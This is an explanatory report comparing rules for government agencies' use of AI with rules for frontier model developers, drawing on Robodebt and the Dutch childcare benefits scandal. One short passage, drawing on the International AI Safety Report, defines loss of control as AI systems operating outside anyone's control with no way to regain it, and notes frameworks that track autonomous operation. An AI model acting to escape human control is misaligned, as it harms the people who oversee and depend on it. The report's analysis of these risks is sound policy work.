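# Ethical Rules for Government Use of AI Compared with Norms for Frontier Model Developers

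## The two kinds of rules and whom they bind

Governments have written two largely separate sets of rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Public-sector rules are the laws, directives and guidelines that control how government bodies themselves use AI, for example to screen benefit claims or match faces. Developer rules are the laws, codes and voluntary commitments addressed to the companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Public-sector rules are mainly meant to protect privacy and civil liberties and to keep decisions accountable. Developer rules are meant more to prevent large-scale harm, such as from cyberattacks, biological weapons, or models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Most of the rules in both sets date from 2019 or later.

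### From the model to the claimant

A federal benefits agency might use AI to help decide a veteran's claim for disability compensation. The developer ("provider" in EU law) is the company that trains a large language model and sells access to it. A contractor connects the model to medical records and policy manuals, and sells the agency a tool that reads case files and recommends approval or denial. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system for its own purposes. An official looks at the recommendation and decides the claim, and the veteran gets a letter with the decision.

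Developer rules apply at the start of this chain, usually before anyone knows that the model will be used to read disability files. They cover what malicious people could do with the model, how well the company protects it from theft, and what the company does when a test finds something alarming. A model whose developer follows all of these rules may still misread a rheumatologist's note.

Public-sector rules apply to agencies. In the United States, they come mainly from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), OMB's current memo, known as M-25-21, instructs the heads of executive departments and agencies on any AI they develop, use or acquire. It sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights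 or safety. AI used in the veteran's claim would almost certainly qualify.

The rules cover the contractor between the developer and the agency least. OMB's memo applies to it only through the agency, mostly through contract terms. In the EU, a contractor can at least ask the developer for documentation, and companies that have signed the EU's code of practice promise to provide it within 14 days. If an agency has no access to the code, model or data, Vought's memo requires it to test from outside, either by querying the service and observing the outputs or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

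OMB wrote much of the memo for people in the veteran's position, but they cannot sue under it. A footnote states that the memo governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. If the agency skips its impact assessment (the written analysis, made before use, of a system's effects on people), the veteran must seek a remedy under other law, such as the benefits statutes or the constitutional guarantee of due process.

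The memo also does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies need not follow the high-impact practices, though OMB encourages them to, and the Defense Department need not list its individual uses. The memo does not apply to state governments either, though their agencies run unemployment insurance and much of Medicaid. IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, lists California, Kentucky, Texas, Vermont and Virginia among the states that have regulated their own governments' use of AI by legislation or executive action.

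### How binding is "binding"?

A law binds everyone within its scope, whether they agree to it or not, and a regulator or court usually enforces it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are laws.

A directive to agencies works differently because the centre of government is instructing its own departments. They must obey, but the centre also enforces the directive and can change it. OMB issued the predecessor of M-25-21 on 28 March 2024 and replaced it on 3 April 2025. Congress has limited this discretion, however. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memo of this kind, and agencies must publish plans for complying with it every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act also requires them to keep inventories of their AI uses. A new president can therefore rewrite most of the memo, but only Congress can remove these requirements while those statutes run.

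Voluntary codes bind only those who sign them, and how strongly they bind depends on what backs them. The AI Act backs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may follow the Code or show by another appropriate method that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act. The American commitments of 2023 had no comparable statute to back them.

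Companies also make voluntary commitments. A safety framework is a developer's published plan linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model. The company writes both and can revise them. But legislators have started to make such commitments legally binding. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its own plan can also violate state law.

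### The public-sector line

Canada acted early, issuing its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 through the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal public service. Before a department automates all or part of an administrative decision, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire. The score determines how much explanation, outside review and human involvement the decision needs. The Board has since amended the directive, which remains in force.

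In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. It set principles for trustworthy AI in federal agencies and told them to inventory the AI they used. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 led to the first full set of operating rules. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), also known as M-24-10, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply a list of minimum practices to their riskier systems or stop using them. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and Vought's M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 that April. M-25-21 also covers independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 13960 excluded by definition.

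A comparison of the two memos supports the view of the IAPP's reporter that they are fundamentally similar, at least in their administrative requirements, although the White House described the new policy as a fundamental shift. OMB kept the chief AI officers, the governance boards chaired by a deputy secretary, and the annual public inventories. It also kept the requirements for an impact assessment, testing before deployment, a reviewer who had no part in building the system, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a route to appeal. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. OMB also kept, nearly word for word, the provision that lets a chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

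The structure of the tiers changed most. Young's memo distinguished "safety-impacting" from "rights-impacting" AI and attached additional duties to the latter. Vought's memo has the single category of high-impact AI. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the IAPP that agencies would find this significantly easier because they now have only one determination to make. That is probably right, but when OMB merged the tiers, it also removed or weakened most of the additional duties, which were the ones that most directly concerned individuals.

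M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI use resulted in an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. Agencies also had to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, with exceptions for work such as fraud detection. They had to test whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups and whether the model could be using other attributes as proxies for race or age. M-25-21 contains none of these requirements. It also replaces the duty to consult affected communities with a duty to offer the public, where appropriate, a way to submit feedback.

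Some of the requirements that were dropped or weakened had applied beyond the rights-impacting tier. Young had told agencies not to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks, and had required a human review at least once a year. Vought asks agencies to state expected benefits and potential impacts, but omits that test and asks for periodic human review only "where feasible". Vought also drops the advice to consider the environmental impact of large models when buying them.

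The IAPP is right that the emphasis on algorithmic bias has disappeared. Agencies are no longer instructed to measure disparities, but their impact assessments must still cover effects on civil rights and describe planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination.

Vought's memo also made it easier for agencies to exempt systems from the rules. OMB presumes that certain uses, such as benefit decisions, are high-impact. Under Young's memo, only the chief AI officer could decide that such a system did not meet the definition, and the decision required a documented risk assessment. Now "an appropriate agency official" may decide, and must notify the chief AI officer in writing. Pilot programmes are exempt from the required practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply those practices where practicable.

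The veteran can therefore still appeal, but the rules no longer require the agency to disclose that software recommended the denial. Other law may still require the agency to explain its decision. But a veteran who doesn't know that software was involved would have difficulty arguing that it made a mistake.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they follow the new practices. Since September 2026, a presidential order has also required them to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". According to Dickey in *AI by any other name*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

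### The developer line

Developer rules began as promises. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, groups the commitments under safety, security and trust, and lists security testing done partly by independent experts as one of them. O'Brien and Miller, who reported on the announcement, pointed out that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

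In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the American one and included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining when a model's risks would become intolerable. These commitments were also voluntary, but the safety framework gave later legislators a specific document they could require.

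The EU's Code of Practice followed in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models broadly, while its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Code helps companies meet obligations in the AI Act that took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the timetable, the European Commission could use its powers to demand information, get access to models or order recalls from 2 August 2026.

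American states then legislated where Congress had not. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier developers, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump signed an executive order that month directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

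The federal approach has stayed voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note on an order of June 2026, advises companies to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. Skadden also sees some continuity with the Biden-era commitments, although the order contrasts itself with them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that an August White House meeting with the leading companies produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found that the White House had no plans to release the details beyond a select group of companies. OMB's memo for agencies, by contrast, is public in full.

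The most recent federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a two-page document on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Four of those companies had made the White House commitments of July 2023, and Nvidia had joined them that September. The other three companies from July 2023, Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft, did not sign the accord. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

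Only two of the developer instruments in the table, the state laws, bind companies directly. The EU Code gets its legal force from the AI Act. The public-sector instruments are all binding, but only within the government that issued them.

| Instrument | Date | Addressed to | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public-sector rules** | | | | |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | 2019 | Federal departments | Binding directive | In force, as amended |
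| US Executive Order 13960 | December 2020 | Federal agencies, except independent regulators | Binding order | In force |
| OMB memo M-24-10 | March 2024 | Federal agencies | Binding directive | Replaced in April 2025 |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | April 2025 | Federal agencies, including independent regulators | Binding directive; creates no rights for the public | In force |
| **Developer rules** | | | | |
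| White House commitments | July 2023 | Seven companies at launch | Voluntary | Pledge, no statute behind it |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Sixteen companies at launch | Voluntary | Pledge, no statute behind it |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | In use; enforcement of the law from August 2026 |
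| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Frontier developers | State law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Large frontier developers | State law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US framework for review of frontier models | August 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Voluntary | Unpublished |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Six companies | Voluntary | Pledge, no statute behind it |

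## The harms each kind of rule is meant to prevent, and whose interests count

A benefits agency has powers over its claimants that few companies have over their customers. It can stop a payment, demand documents, and take money from a tax refund or a bank account. Claimants who object to their treatment cannot go elsewhere, because no other agency pays the benefit. Administrative law therefore generally requires officials to stay within their legal powers, give reasons for their decisions, and treat like cases alike. Public-sector rules for AI are meant to preserve those duties when software does part of the work.

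In the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) called it fundamental that a debt have a proper legal basis before the state demands payment. The judge pointed to the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the government and benefit recipients, many of whom were poorly equipped to challenge a demand.

### Robodebt

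Murphy was ruling on Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in a period, and compared each fortnight's share with what the person had reported. The parties to the case called this income averaging.

Suppose someone earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spread the earnings over the whole year at A$650 a fortnight, so the claimant appeared to have concealed that amount each fortnight while on benefits. The department told the claimant to explain the gap and declared a debt if the explanation fell short, so claimants in effect had to disprove debts for which it had no proper evidence.

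In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a later judgment in the same case, Beach (2026) put the unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly by deducting money from later benefit payments. The Prime Minister of Australia's press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

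The software did what its designers intended, but the method was unlawful. In late 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging might conflict with the law, which required officials to consider what people actually earned each fortnight. A Royal Commission, quoted by Beach, found that the proposal to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. The proposal also falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it.

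In 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million, finding "a massive failure of public administration" but little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered thousands of documents. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The case was reopened because of the documents. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the first. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it. For the first time, the settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Because the parties settled, no trial has tested whether officials knew they were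 acting unlawfully.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that anyone subject to an automated decision have a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that departments say in plain language that they use automation, and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. Much of this resembles the public-sector rules for AI, although Robodebt's central calculation was simple division and did not involve AI.

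### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A learning algorithm caused only part of the harm in the Dutch case. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry report from the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how the tax administration often paid childcare allowance before checking claims. Under an approach officials called "all or nothing", it could then set the allowance to zero and demand all of it back if it found an error, such as a parent not having paid the full personal contribution.

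Parents whom the administration suspected of malice or gross negligence could not get a personal repayment plan. They had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments, and those who could not pay risked losing their cars or homes. At some childcare organisations suspected of fraud, officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents before investigating any of them individually.

The algorithm learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including Dutch citizenship, to pick out suspect applications for officials to examine by hand. The House of Representatives reports that the country's data protection authority found this use of citizenship improper and discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. An algorithm without that indicator would have chosen different parents, but under "all or nothing," officials could still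 have reclaimed a year's allowance over a small mistake.

The inquiry committee concluded that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. When parliament passed the benefits law, the cabinet had rejected a hardship clause, in effect because the benefits office had to run like a machine. The courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019, so for years an appeal gave Dutch parents little protection. In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal interpreted the law correctly, but the department ignored its decisions.

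By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of ministerial answers to parliament. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion, of which just over €1.7 billion went to parents through the main compensation schemes. A recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. Redress has been slow. Courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

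Compensation cannot make up for some losses. Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025) reports that the authorities took 2,090 children of affected parents into care according to the statistics agency, and 3,058 according to the justice department.

Even the number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The ministry responded that it could not tell without reassessing every file, according to NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026). A July letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. The state secretary argued that mailing records show that the tax administration sent parents a standard letter,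 but not whether or how they replied, and refused to reopen the assessments. The figure of 43,753 therefore counts the parents the government has accepted as victims, and the government cannot determine from its own records how many it wronged.

In both countries the government also had a financial reason to find overpayments. Australia's cabinet expected the budget package that introduced Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. The Dutch tax administration received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum each year by awarding fewer benefits wrongly. An agency with that incentive is a poor judge of its own software, which is a good reason to have someone outside the project review it.

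### The case for rules on developers

A frontier model can affect people almost anywhere, including people who have never used it, whereas Robodebt could harm only people in one government's records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Every user of a model gets much the same abilities, and a way around its safeguards that works for one user may work for many.

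Developers can change or withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but they cannot recall one after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many of the requirements in developer rules therefore apply before release, while a single company still controls the model.

These rules mainly address help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

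Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, though systems were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement may no longer hold.

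The two kinds of rules therefore rest on different evidence. Courts and inquiries have counted, at least roughly, the victims of Robodebt and the Dutch scandal. Evidence of AI's use in cyberattacks is also solid, but the case for preparing against loss of control depends more on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Governments thus face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to severe harm. Waiting seems the worse mistake when the harm would be irreversible, but that does not show that any particular rule works.

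Companies' own safety frameworks mostly cover the same few dangers, based on a count of the risks that Bengio and colleagues list from twelve frameworks.

| Risk named in the framework | Frameworks, of 12 | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattack | 11 | All except Naver; Anthropic lists it as under assessment |
| Loss of control, autonomous operation or AI that automates AI research | 9 | All except Cohere, Meta and Nvidia |
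| Manipulation | 3 | G42, Google and Nvidia |
| Discrimination | 2 | Cohere and Nvidia |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | Cohere |

Nvidia's framework covers unlawful discrimination "at scale". Cohere's is closer to a benefits agency's concerns because it includes harm from ordinary use, such as an output that leads to illegal discrimination. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks put less emphasis on other prominent risks, such as unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent.

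Their own report has similar limits. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition omits these to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and is meant to complement other assessments, including those of a United Nations panel. The omission reflects a division of labour and is not evidence that discrimination has become less of a problem.

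### What governments and companies wrote about before 2020

The division between rules that protect civil liberties and rules that prevent catastrophe is recent. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. These were codes, principles, frameworks and policy strategies, totaling more than 4,000 pages, all in English or in translation. Two coders from a team of four read each document and scored 25 ethical concepts as absent (0), a minor topic (1) or a major topic (2). The team also recorded how open the drafting process was and how much each document engaged with law.

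Governments, companies and non-governmental organisations all prioritised transparency, fairness, privacy and safety. Governments gave disproportionate attention to economic growth and unemployment. Companies covered the narrowest range of topics and favoured those that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy and explainability. Non-governmental organisations covered the widest range and put more emphasis on accountability. All three groups neglected existential risk.

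These results are most useful as a baseline, because the documents predate ChatGPT and every developer instrument described so far. They suggest that companies don't naturally focus on catastrophic risk, nor governments on civil liberties. Part of the difference may come from the type of document, since a national AI strategy is more likely to discuss growth than a directive to a benefits agency is.

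The 2026 list of safety frameworks by Bengio and colleagues offers a newer comparison, but only among companies. None of the twelve frameworks lists privacy as a covered risk, although company ethics documents often emphasised privacy before 2020. Companies may well address it elsewhere, such as in privacy policies. The list does not score government documents, so it cannot show whether the two sectors have moved closer together or further apart.

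### Who writes the rules, and who is missing

Schiff and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of public-sector documents came from an open or partly open drafting process, with features such as public hearings or workshops. The share for company documents was under a quarter.

The EU's Code of Practice departs from that pattern. Independent experts drafted it in a process with about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil-society groups. Companies had a more direct role in the American commitments, which they agreed with the White House, and they write their own safety frameworks. Industry also takes part in the scientific assessment of these risks. Eight of the twelve companies in the table above are among the industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*, although its writing team had full discretion over the content.

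| | Public-sector rules | Developer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Central government bodies, such as OMB and Canada's Treasury Board | Legislators, independent experts (EU Code) and the companies themselves |
| Who has a say | Agencies, and the public to varying degrees | Developers, researchers and civil-society groups |
| Who bears the harm | Claimants and others subject to official decisions | Users, and people who may never have used the model |
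| Who is often absent | People on low incomes, and people who do not know that software assessed them | People in countries with no part in the rules, and claimants at agencies that build on the model |

Government consultation often fails to reach the people with most at stake. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) warns that AI systems now make decisions, on matters such as food assistance and Medicaid, that can affect tens of millions of low-income Americans. It says too many state leaders ask how to use AI without first asking whether they should. The Robodebt commission recommended consulting advocacy bodies before any project that modifies the social security system, and listening to frontline staff when designing new programmes. In 2025, by contrast, OMB dropped the duty to consult affected communities.

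Agencies have little excuse for this, because they know who their claimants are. Australia's department had contact details for the people it pursued and could have asked a few hundred of them how they earned their income. Many had casual or intermittent work, so averaging their income was bound to produce errors.

Developers face a harder problem because nobody can list the future victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Experts have to represent them, and experts can disagree about which dangers are real. But some of the people whom developer rules leave out can be identified. For example, when a company knows that government agencies use its model to assess claims, it could consult organisations that represent claimants.

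### Where the contrast breaks down

Developers' products can harm individuals too. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. They also report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image had no more choice about it than a benefits claimant has about dealing with a government agency. If lack of choice justifies protecting individuals against the state, it is also a reason to protect them from this kind of harm.

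The usual argument for leaving individual harm out of developer rules is that a user or deployer normally causes it, and that privacy, consumer and criminal law apply to them. This is reasonable when a contractor adapts a model for a benefits office. The argument is much weaker when the developer sells a chatbot directly to the public, because the same company then builds the model and decides how to offer it. In that case, the omission makes sense only if other laws cover the harm.

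Governments can also contribute to catastrophe. State-linked groups are among the attackers who use general-purpose AI, and armed forces buy frontier models. But OMB's memo excludes AI in national security systems, so the main public-sector rules largely don't cover the American government's most dangerous uses. The supplier's usage policy may be one of the few written limits on those uses that outsiders can read, which helps explain why the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such limits attracted so much attention.

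Software much simpler than a frontier model can also have large-scale effects. Robodebt applied one faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, with fatal consequences for some. This resembles developers' worry that a single flaw could reach everyone at once. Agencies could therefore learn from developers' habit of testing before release, even when the software is simple.

The contrast is therefore better understood as one between two ways harm reaches people than as one between companies and governments. In the benefits cases, a public body made a decision about a person it could identify, so giving that person notice, reasons and an appeal could in principle have corrected the decision. A hospital that loses its patient records to an AI-assisted attacker has no decision to appeal, so its protection depends on its own security and on what the developer did before the attacker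 got access to the model.

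## What brings an AI system under the rules

Public-sector rules apply to an AI system because of how an agency uses it, while developer rules apply because of the model a company has trained, regardless of how customers later use it. An agency can therefore be subject to strict public-sector rules for a simple tool and almost none for a far more powerful one in the same office.

Suppose a federal police agency uses a small program to match suspects' photographs against a gallery of faces. OMB presumes that identifying criminal suspects is a high-impact use, and under Vought's memo a system can count as AI even if it has few parameters or little training data. The company that made the program, however, has no duties under the developer rules. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, even the EU's basic duties for general-purpose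 models start with models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video, none of which a face matcher generates.

The same agency might use a frontier model to summarise the minutes of its staff meetings. The model's developer has to follow the developer rules. The agency doesn't have to follow the high-impact practices, because the minutes aren't used to take away anyone's rights or benefits. The agency has only general duties, such as keeping an inventory of its AI uses.

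### The American high-impact test

Vought's definition has two parts, and a use must meet both. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
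- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

Most disputes will probably be about how much a decision relies on the AI's output, since few people would deny that a job or a benefit matters. The memo does not define "a principal basis", though "a" rather than "the" suggests that an output can qualify alongside other evidence. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

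OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact.

| Field | Uses on OMB's list | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | Critical infrastructure and emergency services; robots and vehicles; attack or active defence; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of equipment whose failure would be dangerous | 5 |
| Policing and identification | Suspects, crime forecasts, sentencing and parole; picking individuals out of a crowd by biometrics | 2 |
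| Security and trade | Access to government buildings; sanctions and export controls | 2 |
| Health | Diagnosis, treatment, medical devices, allocation of care under public insurance | 1 |
| Benefits and services | Applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection, penalties | 1 |
| Immigration | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry or residence | 1 |
| Federal employment | Screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline, dismissal | 1 |
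| Speech | Blocking, hiding or limiting protected speech | 1 |
| Translation | Legally binding responses, or exchanges that directly inform an agency's decision | 1 |

The presumption is weaker than it looks because it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision, which is half of what the definition already requires. According to a footnote, AI can play a part in a listed activity without being high-impact. An official can therefore take a listed use out of the high-impact category by documenting that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. The chief AI officer can reverse this determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons. Agencies reclassified some of their systems in April 2026, when the deadline for the high-impact practices arrived.

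Such a determination frees an agency from all the high-impact practices for that system. Under a waiver, the system stays in the high-impact category and is excused only from particular practices, and the chief AI officer has to recertify the waiver every year.

### The hiring memo of August 2026

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has shown how far the idea of a principal basis can stretch. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from OPM's director to department heads, named four uses that OPM considers generally not high-impact:

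- drafting job announcements, interview questions and similar material
- supporting the evaluation of individual applicants, including résumé screening
- checking files for completeness before a final job offer
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate

The support for evaluating applicants matters most, because OMB's list expressly includes pre-employment screening. Kupor argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, rather than the AI's output. He calls the test "functional, not formal". The use is still high-impact if officials merely approve what the software produces, or if the recorded reason for rejecting someone only restates the AI's reason.

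Even AI that scores and ranks candidates can fall outside the high-impact category, but only if each score traces back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and an official can check how the AI reached it. If nobody can check that, OPM would treat the use as high-impact. The memo includes model wording for a determination, with blanks for workflow details. It states that these are OPM's views, not official OMB determinations, and that each agency remains responsible for its own determinations.

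OPM wanted to speed up hiring. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post OPM published with the memo, puts the average time to hire at 87 days (the target is 80) and criticizes agencies for being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the guidance generally a positive step, but objected that a tool can have a large influence on an outcome without counting as high-impact. He said the most striking example was AI that helps evaluate applicants. Several agencies had already treated tools as low-impact in their latest inventories because the tools did not make the decision themselves.

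Kupor's distinction is reasonable in principle, because a summary that an official checks against the whole file is not the reason for the decision. But the exemption depends on officials reading the file, and AI saves the most time when they read less of it. A manager with 400 applications and a ranked list will probably study the top 20. The applicant in 350th place then loses the job because of the ranking, even if the paperwork records an independent review. If audits show that an agency's review is not working, OPM's model wording commits the agency to reconsider, but the memo does not prescribe a way to test the review. An agency could plant errors in some of the summaries and count how many the officials catch.

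OPM's memo covers only hiring, but a benefits agency could adopt the same reasoning. OMB presumes that the AI in the veteran's disability claim is high-impact. The agency could still rebut that presumption by documenting that an official reads every medical record and reaches an independent conclusion. This would matter little to the veteran if the documentation were accurate, but otherwise it would remove the testing, impact assessment and monitoring that might have exposed the problem.

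### Canada's impact score

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies if a system makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even when an officer makes the final decision. Canadian officials therefore do not have to judge how heavily a decision relies on software. The guide's examples include résumé-screening tools that filter candidates and summaries that officers use to determine eligibility. American agencies could document both as not high-impact.

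The directive also extends beyond AI to rule-based software that replaces or assists judgement, but not to software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. It would probably cover a Canadian system like Robodebt, because Robodebt's averaging, though it resembles a calculation, replaced the assessment of actual earnings that the law required. M-25-21 would not cover an American equivalent, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from human-defined rules.

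The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* calculates a covered system's impact level in four steps.

1. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data (55 points) and about the effects of the decision (52) carry the most weight. The total is the raw impact score.
2. They answer 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points, on matters such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy.
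3. If the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum, the raw score stands. At 80% or above, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level. Level I (little impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%.

A system with a raw score of 98 out of 169 points (58%) is at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), the deduction lowers the score to 83.3 points (49.3%), and the system moves to Level II. With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), it would stay at Level III.

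A department just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to find one more point. But the deduction doesn't always change the level. A system that starts at 65% ends at about 55% and remains at Level III.

It makes sense for the score to reward mitigation, because this gives departments an incentive to consult people and keep an audit trail. But an audit trail does not make losing an income less serious for a family. The lower level can also bring lighter requirements for outside review and human involvement, even though both are still useful when other safeguards fail.

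The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells officials to choose the option with the lowest score if they do not know the answer to a question. On a risk question, the department's uncertainty therefore makes the system look safer.

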